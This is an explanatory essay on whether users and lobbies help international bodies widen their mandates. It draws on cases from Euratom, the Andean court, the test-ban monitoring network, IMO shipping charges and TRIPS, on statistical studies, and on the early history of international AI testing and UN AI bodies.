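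Differences in domestic support explain Euratom's failure to win a wider mandate better than President de Gaulle's opposition does. Exporters and farmers gained from the EEC and had no national substitute for a European market, whereas Euratom's potential supporters had national programmes. De Gaulle refused to reappoint Euratom's president, Étienne Hirsch, who had defended its independence, but he also obstructed the EEC, which recovered. The comparison is unusually good because the same governments signed both treaties on the same day. It is imperfect because nuclear technology had military uses, and France would probably have guarded it whatever French industry wanted.

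Euratom created one group that depended on it, the roughly 2,000 scientists and technicians in its laboratories. They were too few to win it more authority over the nuclear industry. Governments eventually kept the laboratories open partly by giving them other work, including environmental research from 1973.

### A busy court with one kind of case

The Andean Tribunal of Justice had many more users, but nearly all of them came from one field. Andean countries founded the Andean Pact in 1969 to integrate their economies, and later added the court. When it opened in 1984, the members were Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela. Its design copied that of the European Court of Justice. As in Europe, national judges who have to apply a regional law can ask the regional court what it means, and the court's answer is called a preliminary ruling.

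*Islands of Effective International Adjudication* (Helfer, Alter and Guerzovich, 2009) classified every preliminary ruling the Tribunal had published by the end of 2007.

| Subject | Rulings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trademarks | 1,165 | 87% |
| Patents | 103 | 8% |
| Copyright, industrial designs and other intellectual property | 35 | 3% |
| All other Andean law, including tariffs, taxes and customs | 35 | 3% |
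| Total | 1,338 | |

Of these cases, 1,285 began when somebody challenged a national agency's decision on whether to register a trademark, patent or similar right. A typical dispute went like this:

1. A firm applies to the national agency to register a trademark, and a competitor objects.
2. The agency decides, and the loser appeals to a national court.
3. The national court asks the Tribunal how to interpret the Andean rule.
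4. The agency applies the Tribunal's answer to later applications.

Each round made the rules clearer, which made registration more attractive and produced more applications, disputes and rulings. This is close to the self-reinforcing process that Haas described. Specialist lawyers also contributed by lobbying national judges to refer cases and filing complaints when the judges refused.

The Tribunal didn't create the agencies, however. In its first ten years it issued only 32 preliminary rulings. In the 1990s, governments created or rebuilt their intellectual property agencies under pressure from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Inter-American Development Bank, which also helped pay for them. In 1996 governments gave private parties the right to complain about member states that broke Andean law. So governments widened the Tribunal's powers before most of its constituency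 existed, and the Tribunal's busiest years came afterwards.

The agencies then proved useful allies. In 1997 Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, issued a decree allowing patents on new uses of existing drugs, which Andean law prohibited. Peru's agency gave the American company Pfizer a patent on Viagra, a heart drug found to treat impotence. Peruvian makers of generic drugs complained, the Tribunal ruled against Peru in 2001, and the agency revoked the patent. The government never repealed the decree, but didn't press the agency to apply it. Helfer and colleagues point out that several other Latin American countries accepted such patents, so the Tribunal probably changed the outcome.

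Outside intellectual property, the Andean Tribunal of Justice had no comparable allies. Colombian local authorities discriminated against imported alcohol, and Ecuador and Venezuela complained. The Tribunal ruled against Colombia, but *Nature or Nurture?* (Alter and Helfer 2010) reports that Colombia was still breaking the rules more than a decade later. Tax and customs offices were older than the Andean Pact and already had their own ways of working. Most universities didn't teach Andean law, so few lawyers thought of using it.

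Helfer and colleagues offer two further explanations. Andean rules on other subjects were full of exceptions, partly because governments cared less about regional trade, which made up only about a tenth of their total trade. The Tribunal was also cautious. In a dispute over aluminium tariffs, a company argued that the founding treaty barred governments from raising tariffs on one another's goods. Much the same argument had persuaded the European court in a famous 1963 case, but the Tribunal sided with Colombia. Rulings like this gave other companies little reason to sue.

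Alter and Helfer use the two courts to test whether international judges naturally seek power. In its first quarter-century, the European court issued 1,808 preliminary rulings and 305 rulings on governments' noncompliance. For the Andean Tribunal, they count 1,338 preliminary rulings and 85 noncompliance rulings, although they counted only 70 noncompliance rulings in an earlier article with Guerzovich. Both courts were busy and had nearly the same formal powers, but the European judges regularly extended European law, while the Andean judges rarely extended Andean law.

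Alter and Helfer's explanation is that lawyers who favoured integration helped European judges. They founded associations and taught other lawyers the court's view of European law. Some became judges or officials and looked for suitable test cases. Opinio Juris' *Introduction to Symposium on Transplanting International Courts* (2018) reports that Alter and Helfer's later book describes such movements as absent or poorly organised in the Andes and elsewhere.

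Alter and Helfer consider it implausible that different levels of trade explain the contrast, but the difference in trade was large. In 1958 about a quarter of French, Italian and German trade was with other members of the EEC, and by 1972 the members' share was between 40% and 60%. More trade means more firms with a reason to sue and more lawyers who can earn a living from European law. Trade may therefore have helped to create the supporters whom Alter and Helfer credit for the contrast.

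The Tribunal had a formal mandate over all of Andean law from the start, but its use did not spread to match. Supporters won one small extension. In 1999 the judges refused to let Peru's agency refer a case directly, without waiting for an appeal to a national court. In 2007 they allowed agencies to do so, but this also mainly helped people with trademark and patent disputes.

Support for the Tribunal had limits even in intellectual property. In 2005 it struck down a Colombian decree that gave drug companies exclusive rights over their test data for up to five years, a protection the United States wanted. Four months later, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru adopted an interpretation of Andean law that allowed such protection. Bolivia and Venezuela couldn't vote because they hadn't paid their dues. The decree concerned health ministries, which had never worked with the Tribunal and had no professional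 stake in its rulings.

### Tsunami warnings and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a different problem because people can use its monitoring system even if the treaty never comes into force. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It can come into force only after 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. A preparatory commission in Vienna has meanwhile built most of a worldwide network of 337 stations and laboratories. The stations monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and for radioactive particles and gases.

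The same instruments also detect earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the commission's members agreed to test whether its data could help tsunami warning centres, and in 2006 they made the arrangement permanent. Centres in many countries now receive the data, often sooner than data from other sources. Scientists use it to study volcanoes, whales and the atmosphere, and governments used it to track the spread of radioactive material during the Fukushima accident in 2011.

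So the commission gained new users and a modest new task, largely because of a shock. But a tsunami centre has little reason to lobby for the treaty to come into force, because it already has the data. Entry into force would mainly add the right to inspect the site of a suspected test, which the centre doesn't need. The centres would fight hard to keep the stations running, but they are much less likely to push for a stronger system.

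Scientific support has not been enough to secure American ratification either. The United States Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favour when it needed 67. Some opponents said that inspectors could never detect small tests. The treaty's monitoring network has since detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including a very small first test, but the Senate has not voted again. Better monitoring addresses only some of the objections, since some senators also wanted to keep the option of testing American weapons.

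### Shipowners and the carbon price

Shipping reached the last of the four steps. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that sets safety and pollution rules for ships. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The framework would charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits and put the money into a fund to reward ships that use very clean fuels. The IMO, which had mostly written technical standards, would then collect and spend billions of dollars a year.

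The charge has two levels. Suppose a ship emits 1,000 tonnes more than the stricter target allows, and 400 of those tonnes are also above the looser target. At the proposed opening rates, the owner would pay $100 a tonne for the first 600 tonnes and $380 a tonne for the other 400, or $212,000 in all.

Much of the industry wanted a global system because the EU had already brought shipping into its carbon market, and shipowners, like airlines before them, feared that other regions would add their own charges. The International Chamber of Shipping, the main owners' association, dates from 1921, decades before the IMO, so the IMO did not create this constituency. But the owners were used to working through the IMO and pressed governments to act there.

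Governments were due to formally adopt the framework in October 2025. Instead, they voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Some governments that had supported the framework in April voted for delay. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) describes how, between April and October, the United States threatened trade measures and other retaliation against countries that backed the framework. The threats included visa restrictions and extra port fees.

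The procedure favoured delay because adopting the framework required a two-thirds majority, while adjourning needed only a simple one. Even after a successful vote, governments with more than half the world's registered tonnage could have overturned the result by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. The United States had no veto, but it could make a yes vote expensive for countries that depended on American trade.

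Supporters of the IMO's Net-Zero Framework spent 2026 trying to recover. In March the United States asked the IMO to abandon the framework, and a group of oil producers, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, objected that it lacked consensus (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). Governments kept it unchanged at the spring meeting but agreed to consider amendments. By September, observers thought at least two-thirds of countries favoured a central system of charges and rewards (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*).

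That support still didn't produce a decision. A working group in November ended without an agreed text, and several delegations argued that the pollution treaty did not permit compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). They objected to widening the IMO's mandate in this way, whatever the level of the charge. On 4 December governments put off adoption a second time, and talks will continue in 2027. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries, since most had backed the core of the design. The rules were due to take effect in 2027, but observers now expect 2029, with the emission targets and parts of the charge open to renegotiation, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks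 Stall Again* (2026).

American pressure is the most likely reason for the failure in 2025, given the timing of the threats and the governments that changed sides, but it probably wasn't the only one. Japan abstained that October and the following September proposed replacing the central charge with contributions that shipowners would direct themselves, so it seems to have had a real objection to the design. Industry support was also weaker than it sounded. Several large tanker companies publicly opposed the text in 2025. Before the 2026 winter meeting, 107 shipping organisations called for a workable global framework, which is much easier to support than this particular one. In May 2026 the International Chamber of Shipping said that many governments could not adopt a global system without further changes, and it planned to offer its own ideas, according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net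 Zero Framework* (2026).

The airlines did get their global scheme, but it was cheap and partly voluntary, and the United States wanted an alternative to the European one. In shipping, the United States opposed a more expensive, compulsory scheme. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of American policy from that of price, but neither factor depended on how well the industry had organised.

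### Patent owners choose another body

Patent owners won stronger international rules by moving negotiations to a different international body, as supporters of controls on HFCs later did. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the UN agency for patents, trademarks and copyright. Large companies used it heavily because, since 1978, they had been able to begin seeking patents in many countries with a single application through WIPO. Their fees eventually covered most of its budget.

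Research-based companies also wanted stronger patent rights in developing countries. WIPO was a poor place to ask for them because developing countries had a majority there and, in the early 1980s, were trying to loosen the main patent treaty. WIPO also had no practical way to punish governments that ignored its treaties. American companies led by Pfizer and IBM therefore took their demands to the world trade talks that began in 1986. They formed the Intellectual Property Committee, recruited European and Japanese business federations, and in 1988 published a joint proposal for what a trade agreement should contain.

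The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect with the new World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. It required nearly all members to protect patents for at least twenty years from the date of application, and it let governments enforce the rules through trade sanctions. Much of its content came from WIPO treaties. WIPO officials had spent years trying to persuade Andean governments to follow such rules, but the prospect of trade changed those governments' minds. According to Helfer and colleagues, the governments opposed strong patent rights but accepted TRIPS because it was a condition of joining the new trading system and might end American threats of sanctions.

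The companies that depended on WIPO for a service failed to win the enforcement they wanted there, but they helped give the trade system a mandate it had never had. Studying only WIPO could therefore make its constituency seem weak. The companies had no loyalty to WIPO when they wanted something stronger. WIPO's earlier work also contributed to the new mandate, because negotiators could borrow from its treaties instead of writing every rule from scratch.

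The companies succeeded partly because the American government wanted the same thing and could offer or withhold access to its market. Shipowners had no such ally in 2025. Health campaigners and developing countries that opposed TRIPS also changed forums, taking the issue of drug prices to the World Health Organization (WHO), and in 2001 WTO members declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

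### When the largest member leaves

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the UN. The order tests a more modest claim, that supporters can protect what a body already does.

Many of these organisations had American supporters. American researchers had helped write the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessments of climate science since the start. The list also included the UN's main climate treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Not all the supporters were academics or campaigners. The International Cotton Advisory Committee was on the list, although it is based in Washington and publishes figures that the cotton trade uses, and the United States is one of the world's biggest cotton exporters. The United States also completed its withdrawal from the WHO that month, over the objections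 of American medical associations.

Large companies sometimes fared no better. In November 2024 the head of the oil company ExxonMobil urged Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement on climate change, but Trump ordered a withdrawal on his first day back in office. ExxonMobil considered the agreement useful but could easily operate without it. Similarly, an American cotton trader can get most of the figures it needs from the Department of Agriculture.

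The order mostly left out bodies whose users would have found it harder to manage without them, including the IMO, ICAO, WIPO and the ozone treaty. Shipowners, airlines, patent owners and refrigerant makers may have influenced that choice, and the contrast between the ozone and climate treaties fits this explanation. But American officials said they wanted to concentrate on standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, and the administration had its own reasons to dislike climate agreements. Without evidence of what these industries said in private, we can't tell from the list how much was due to their influence and how much to the government's strategy.

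A body also keeps its formal mandate when a government withdraws. The climate panel's task is still to assess the science, though it has lost an important source of money and government support. American universities had already formed an alliance in 2025 to nominate scientists for the panel's reports after the government stopped taking part, but the alliance couldn't take the government's place when member states approve a report line by line.

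Trump acted without a vote in Congress, so the supporters had little opportunity to bargain. A later president could rejoin many of these organisations just as quickly. Lawyers disagree about whether returning to the climate treaty would need a new two-thirds vote in the Senate, which would be much harder for its supporters to win than it was in 1992.

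## Statistical studies and surveys across many organisations

American opposition probably stopped the shipping charge in 2025, and American support helped patent owners win stronger rules in the 1990s. To find out whether international bodies usually follow their most powerful member, researchers need a measure they can compare across many bodies. Formal mandates aren't ideal because governments rarely amend them. In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (2026), Liu uses job advertisements, which appear all the time and describe what an organisation wants its staff to do.

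### What international organisations hire people to do

Liu gathered 630,500 job postings that 234 organisations published between 2007 and early 2024. After sorting 3,106 of them by hand, Liu trained a language model on the results and used it to sort the rest into 27 subjects, including health, trade and AI. A posting that deals with three subjects counts as a third of a job in each. Averaging an organisation's postings for each quarter gives the share of its advertised work that goes to each subject.

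Job postings reveal changes in an organisation's work that don't appear in its mandate. UNESCO's formal commitment to education has stayed the same since its foundation, but education's share of its job postings has fallen. Only about 60% of the IAEA's advertised work concerns energy, and the rest includes health, the environment and farming. However, hiring people for new work doesn't change an organisation's mandate. A director can hire ten AI specialists without any government voting on it, but this doesn't give them the right to inspect a laboratory.

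Liu uses a statistical design called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two groups of organisations around the same event. Suppose, with invented figures, that telecommunications and AI rise from 5% to 30% of advertised work in one group, and from 5% to 7% in another that had no reason to react to the event. The second group's 2-point rise is the estimate of what would have happened in the first group without the event, so the remaining 23 points of the first group's rise are the estimated effect. This estimate is sound only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Liu finds that they mostly did in the quarters before each event, which supports the assumption but can't rule out that something else affected one group at the same time as the event.

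For AI, the event is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparison goes like this:

1. Liu sets aside 24 organisations with little connection to AI, such as the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources, as the comparison group.
2. For each of the other organisations, Liu treats the member with the largest economy as the major principal.
3. Liu looks at whether that country mentioned AI more often in its speeches to the UN General Assembly after the release.
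4. Liu then estimates the effect separately for organisations whose major principal had given AI a higher priority and for those whose major principal had not.

Liu did the same for climate change around the 2015 Paris negotiations. A third comparison covers the reverse case, Donald Trump's election in November 2016, which signalled that the United States would give climate change less priority.

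| Event | Organisations whose major principal changed its priorities | Change in the subject's share of advertised work |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, 2022 | 48 | Telecommunications and AI up 23.7 points |
| Paris climate talks, 2015 | 43 | Climate up 27.5 points |
| Trump's election, 2016 | 11 American-led development organisations | Climate down 26.1 points |
| Trump's election, 2016 | All 38 American-led organisations | Climate down 8.6 points, not statistically significant |

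Liu found that organisations whose major principal had not given the subject a higher priority showed no significant change after either ChatGPT or Paris. Liu concludes that international organisations take up a new subject only when their major principal prioritises it, and cut back when the principal stops doing so.

The climate results are more persuasive together than separately. All 11 development organisations that cut back after Trump's election, including the World Bank and the IMF, were among the 43 that had expanded the year before. Climate change had not become less serious, and the organisations' formal mandates were much the same, so the change in American priorities is a natural explanation. Another possibility is that climate hiring had been unusually high after Paris and would have dropped back anyway. Looking at the comparison group doesn't settle this, because few of its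 members had expanded in 2015.

### How much the AI estimate can bear

Most of the 23.7-point rise probably isn't AI hiring. Liu combined AI with telecommunications, a category that also covers the internet and postal services, because so few postings were about AI. Across all the organisations, AI stayed at a small fraction of 1% of advertised work.

Nearly all of the 48 organisations that expanded are European, from the European Central Bank to the EU's fisheries agency. This is partly because Liu manually classified the United States, China and Indonesia as not prioritising international AI governance, although all three also mentioned AI in their speeches. Liu reasoned that the United States preferred decentralised regulation, China would accept governance only through the UN, and Indonesia was mainly interested in redistribution to developing countries. These judgements are defensible,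 but because the United States has the largest economy in most UN bodies, they put those bodies in the group that Liu's theory predicts won't react. The study therefore comes close to comparing European organisations with all others.

An EU law on the digital resilience of the financial sector also came into force at about that time, in January 2023. It gave the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, all in Liu's group of 48, the new job of overseeing the technology companies that banks and insurers rely on. The authorities would have needed more technical staff even without ChatGPT. Liu reports that leaving out the European Commission doesn't change the result, but that test still includes the agencies that had to carry out new EU laws.

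The estimates also depend on choices that another researcher might have made differently. In a simpler check, which follows the organisations over time without a comparison group, the immediate jump for AI and telecommunications ranges from 10.7 to 27.8 points, depending on which quarters Liu includes. At the lowest estimate, the true jump could easily be zero. In conference slides from 2025, Liu put the climate effect at 55%, twice the later estimate. Liu identified the major principal by headquarters, voting shares and funding in the slides, but by the size of its economy in the later version. The later rule makes the Asian Development Bank an American-led organisation, although Liu describes at length how much influence Japan has there. The comparison group for the Paris talks has only four organisations.

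The direction of the effect is therefore easier to believe than its size, and the climate evidence is stronger than the AI evidence.

### Whether staff or governments move first

Liu also asked whether governments pay for the extra work. Governments often earmark their contributions for particular purposes, and Liu matched the job postings with 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, covering 90 of the organisations. If governments were paying for expansion, more climate money in one year should lead to more climate hiring in the next, but it did not. Liu infers that senior staff move first, because they expect the major principal to reward them with attention and resources later.

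Interviews with 14 people who had worked for or with 11 organisations support this. A former senior IMF official told Liu that the Fund takes up subjects such as climate and health because it needs to stay relevant. At the World Bank, managers filter junior staff's proposals according to what they think the major principal wants. These officials are ambitious, as Barnett and Finnemore's theory describes, but they choose their ambitions with one government in mind. They sometimes misjudge what that government wants. In 2023, American officials complained about the IMF's climate work even though President Biden wanted more international cooperation on climate.

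The Caribbean Development Bank's experience suggests that broad support may not be enough to widen a mandate. According to one of its former senior staff, many member governments and the bank's own officials wanted it to do more with the private sector, but Canada wasn't interested and the idea struggled to get on the agenda. Canada did care about gender issues, and the bank has increasingly worked on those. This is one person's account of one bank, but it is consistent with a result in Liu's 2025 slides. Liu found no significant growth in AI and telecommunications work in organisations where the United States is the major principal, even though European governments belong to many of them.

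Liu doesn't measure lobbying, so these findings don't show that domestic constituencies are powerless. American companies may help set the American government's priorities, and the staff of international bodies may then respond to those priorities. If so, constituencies matter a great deal, but mainly in countries whose governments' priorities influence the staff.

### Which organisations gain new subjects

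In *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) tracked the formal mandates of 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010, counting how many of 25 policy subjects each organisation covered each year. They wanted to know why some organisations keep adding subjects and others hardly change.

They first distinguish two kinds of organisation. A general-purpose organisation brings together countries that have something in common, and its founding agreement is open-ended. The EU's treaties, for example, refer to "an ever closer union", and one article lets member governments, if unanimous, act to meet the treaties' aims even where the treaties don't provide the necessary powers. A task-specific organisation admits any country affected by a particular problem, and its agreement sets out fairly exactly what it will do. The International Whaling Commission, which regulates whale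 hunting, is one example.

Hooghe and colleagues expect open-ended agreements to lead to growth because they let governments respond to problems nobody could predict. But signing one is risky, since a government can't know what it will later have to accept. The researchers therefore expect governments to sign one only with countries they understand and trust. To test this, the researchers measured how similar an organisation's members were in religion, culture, geography, political system and legal tradition.

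Both parts of the theory hold up fairly well. Hooghe and colleagues report in the book's online appendix that organisations with similar members and open-ended agreements added more subjects in nearly every version of the analysis. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity, roughly the typical distance between an organisation and the average, multiplies the odds of an open-ended agreement by more than four. According to the book's introduction, the theory explains more than half of the variation in scope over time, but most versions in the appendix explain between 38% and 49%. The most extreme exception is the United Nations, which has an open-ended agreement although its members are so different that its predicted chance of having one is only about 13%.

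Hooghe and colleagues found that having one dominant member made no reliable difference to an organisation's growth. This is compatible with Liu's finding, because Liu measured whether the dominant member wanted the organisation to take on the new subject. If dominant members push for growth in some years and block it in others, the average effect of having one could be close to zero.

Another result slightly supports the constituency claim. Organisations with more democratic members tended to add more subjects, as one would expect if growth depended on groups that are free to organise. But this result is statistically significant in only four of the seven versions of the main analysis, and in three of those four only by a lenient standard. Democracies could also cooperate more widely for other reasons, such as finding one another's promises easier to believe.

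The book has no measure of interest groups. Hooghe and colleagues deliberately leave out conflicts over who gains and loses from cooperation, apart from a few statistical controls. They also warn against saying that an open-ended agreement causes an organisation to grow, because governments think ahead and write open-ended agreements when they want growth and precise ones when they fear it. The wording of a narrow body's mandate may therefore be better evidence of what its founders intended than of what its supporters could later achieve.

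An organisation that takes on more subjects may also gain more authority. According to Hooghe and colleagues, unanimous decisions become hard to reach when an organisation handles many subjects, so its members have reason to accept majority votes and let independent officials set the agenda. Nationalist opposition at home can stop them, even when the practical need is strong.

### The full loop in Europe

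Neither Liu nor Hooghe and colleagues observe the middle step of the constituency claim, in which people who use a body organise and ask for a broader mandate. The closest statistical test of the whole sequence is *Constructing polities and markets* (2002), by the sociologist Neil Fligstein and the political scientist Alec Stone Sweet. They tested the idea that the institutions governing a market feed back into economic activity, using yearly European Community figures for trade between members, cases that national courts referred to the European court, new European legislation, and lobby groups in Brussels.

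Their theory is close to the one Stone Sweet developed with Sandholtz, in which firms that trade across borders seek common rules and court rulings extend them. It differs by adding a feedback loop through lobby groups. As European institutions replace national rules with common ones, firms and others set up organisations in Brussels to influence those rules and press for more. The common rules also make trade easier, and the process repeats.

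Fligstein and Stone Sweet found that these activities had become connected and that the connections reinforced one another. Stone Sweet (2005) later described the result as a "self-sustaining, dynamic system". The finding is the best statistical evidence for the constituency claim, because the data include the lobby groups and the rules they lobbied about helped bring them to Brussels.

The statistics can't fully establish what caused what, because all four activities increased over the same decades. Anything else that grew in that period, such as television ownership in Europe, would also correlate with European legislation. Methods for correcting for shared trends work poorly with fewer than forty yearly observations of a single organisation.

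More legislation isn't the same as a broader mandate. The Community could pass thousands of regulations under the powers governments gave it in 1957. The first major revision of those powers, the Single European Act, came only in 1986, after negotiations between governments. The loop might explain why the Community used its mandate so energetically, while Moravcsik's theory explains why governments extended it. Europe may also be unusual. The Andean Tribunal had a very similar design and a treaty with similar ambitions, but the process took hold there only in intellectual property.

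### Do official bodies attract lobbies?

National politics provides further evidence that official activity attracts lobbyists. *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (2005), by Beth Leech and colleagues, compared lobbyists' disclosure reports with the activity of Congress in different policy areas. It found more lobbying in areas where Congress was more active, and argues that government attracts interest groups as well as responding to them. The direction of causation is uncertain, since Congress may hold hearings because lobbyists have asked for them. Congress can also tax, spend and ban things, which gives lobbyists much more reason to approach it than a body that only publishes test results.

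Lobbyists do go to the World Trade Organization, a more powerful international body. Marcel Hanegraaff and colleagues, in *Open the Door to More of the Same?* (2011), studied nearly 2,000 organisations that attended its ministerial conferences between 1996 and 2009. Opening the conferences to outsiders did not make attendees much more varied. Business groups and organisations from rich countries remained overrepresented, so the groups that speak up at an international body may be a poor sample of the people it affects.

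International organisations have become more open to private groups. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026), cites an estimate that 56% of them gave private groups some form of access in 1990 and more than 90% did two decades later. The best predictor of openness was how democratic an organisation's members were. But Daugirdas also notes that it is easier to show that private groups are present than to measure what they achieve, and that governments can shut them out again.

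A constituency can become so influential that governments act against it. By 2012 the Gates Foundation was the second-largest contributor to the World Health Organization, ahead of every member state except the United States, and almost all its money was for projects the foundation had chosen. Developing countries then led a successful effort to regulate how the WHO deals with private organisations. Similarly, in accounting, professional associations from ten countries had set up a private board to write standards for company accounts, and by 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted them. As the standards spread, critics objected that the board included nobody from outside business, and it was eventually placed under a second board controlled by governments. The private board's success led to a larger public role, which reduced its founders' independence.

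Lobbying by opponents also grows when rules become stricter. In *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics* (2000), Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin argue that industries can see exactly what they stand to lose when trade rules are precise and binding. A furniture maker might ignore a vague promise to lower tariffs at some point, but it has every reason to fight a draft agreement that lists furniture, gives a date and leaves the government no way to back out. Exporters also learn more about what they would gain, so either side could prevail. Goldstein and Martin rely more on reasoning and examples from trade negotiations than on a large statistical comparison, so they can't say how often opponents win.

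### What the public thinks

In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg tested whether messages from political elites change how people see international organisations. Their experiment covered five organisations and almost 10,000 people in three countries. Some participants read praise or criticism of an organisation from national governments, civil society groups or the organisation itself. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so differences between the groups' later answers must come from the messages, apart from random variation.

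Governments and civil society groups changed people's opinions more than the organisations' own statements did, and criticism had more effect than praise. An international body will therefore struggle to win public support by talking about its own achievements, and a hostile national government can damage its reputation more easily than a friendly one can improve it.

The experiment can't show whether a body creates supporters by existing, because all five organisations already existed and participants only read about them. A direct test would have to decide at random who deals with a body. Suppose a new AI testing service received 200 applications from companies and ministries but could accept only 100. If it chose by lottery, researchers could compare what the two groups were asking of their governments two years later. If the accepted applicants were much more likely to support the service,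 that would be strong evidence that it had created supporters. If they were also more likely to want stronger powers for it, that would support the more doubtful claim that people who defend a body go on to ask for it to do more. The test would not show whether governments would listen.

Polls can show whether people like the general idea of international rules for AI. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In it, 70% said AI needs regulation, but 76% favoured international laws when asked about particular kinds of regulation. It makes little sense for more people to want international laws than to want any regulation at all, so the answers evidently depend on how the question is worded.

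In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 55% trusted their own government, 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Many people who favour international AI laws in principle might therefore object to the country leading the body that writes them.

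Neither poll measured how much people care. A minister can safely ignore a large majority on a subject that changes very few votes, but will find it harder to ignore an industry association that has worked for years on that subject alone. General opinion polls include too few members of such groups to support conclusions about them.

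## How the mandates of AI bodies have changed so far

AI bodies are too young for long-term statistics. By December 2026, even the oldest one below was less than three years old. In that time, politicians, scientists and companies asked for many new international powers over AI, but governments granted almost none.

### The testing network loses the word "safety"

In November 2024, government testing institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its members planned to research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, agree on good ways to test it, find shared ways to interpret the results, and help countries at every level of development take part. The founders qualified most of these plans with phrases such as "where appropriate". The network could not require developers to submit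 models or members to share results.

A year later the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, and the membership stayed the same. In its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also stressed that public trust in AI helps people adopt it.

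*Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treats the network's name change as part of a trend. Britain had already turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration had renamed the American institute CAISI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST, the American standards agency, later dropped "safety" from the name of an advisory consortium with about 280 members. Renaming a body doesn't always change its work. The consortium kept some of its earlier work and has a group on chemical and biological security.

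Neither the British announcement nor Hersey and Yoo mention any request from evaluators or developers for a different focus. Most likely, the American and British governments wanted the network to match what they had done at home, which would fit Liu's finding that international bodies follow their major principal. But this explanation is inferred from the timing, and the members may just have wanted a name that described what they were good at.

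The network's work in 2026 was still close to its founding task. By the time its members met in Seoul in July, they had finished their first guidance on good practice for third-party evaluators, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the British institute, AISI. The guidance covers how to decide what a test is for, how to make results comparable, how to bring out a model's full capabilities, and what records to keep. All of this falls under the testing and guidance that the founders planned in 2024. The members intend to write more, particularly on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

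Evaluators who build their procedures on the guidance could eventually become a constituency, but in December the guidance was only about five months old, hardly long enough for anyone to depend on it.

The closest thing to a request from a user came on 1 July, when Rebecca Finlay asked governments to strengthen the network and link its work to the UN's scientific panel on AI, in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026). Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation with more than 150 partners. That summer's best-known AI incident can't explain her request, because it became public only afterwards. But the network did not create her organisation, which dates from 2016, eight years before the network. She also wanted better shared science, which would not have given the network any power over developers.

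### The UN's panel and its annual meeting

UN members decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and agreed on the details in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year it produces a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it can add thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. Military AI is outside its remit. The UN has to support the panel from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations.

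The Assembly adopted these terms without a vote in August, according to the UN General Assembly's record. The following February it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*). The American representative called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to how the UN had chosen the panel's members. The panel's tasks had not changed since August. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

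The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. According to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, the panel found that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy, and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. It also noted that existing safety tools often depend on the limited test data companies disclose. An obvious remedy would be a body with a right to see more than companies disclose, but the panel's terms don't allow it to prescribe one.

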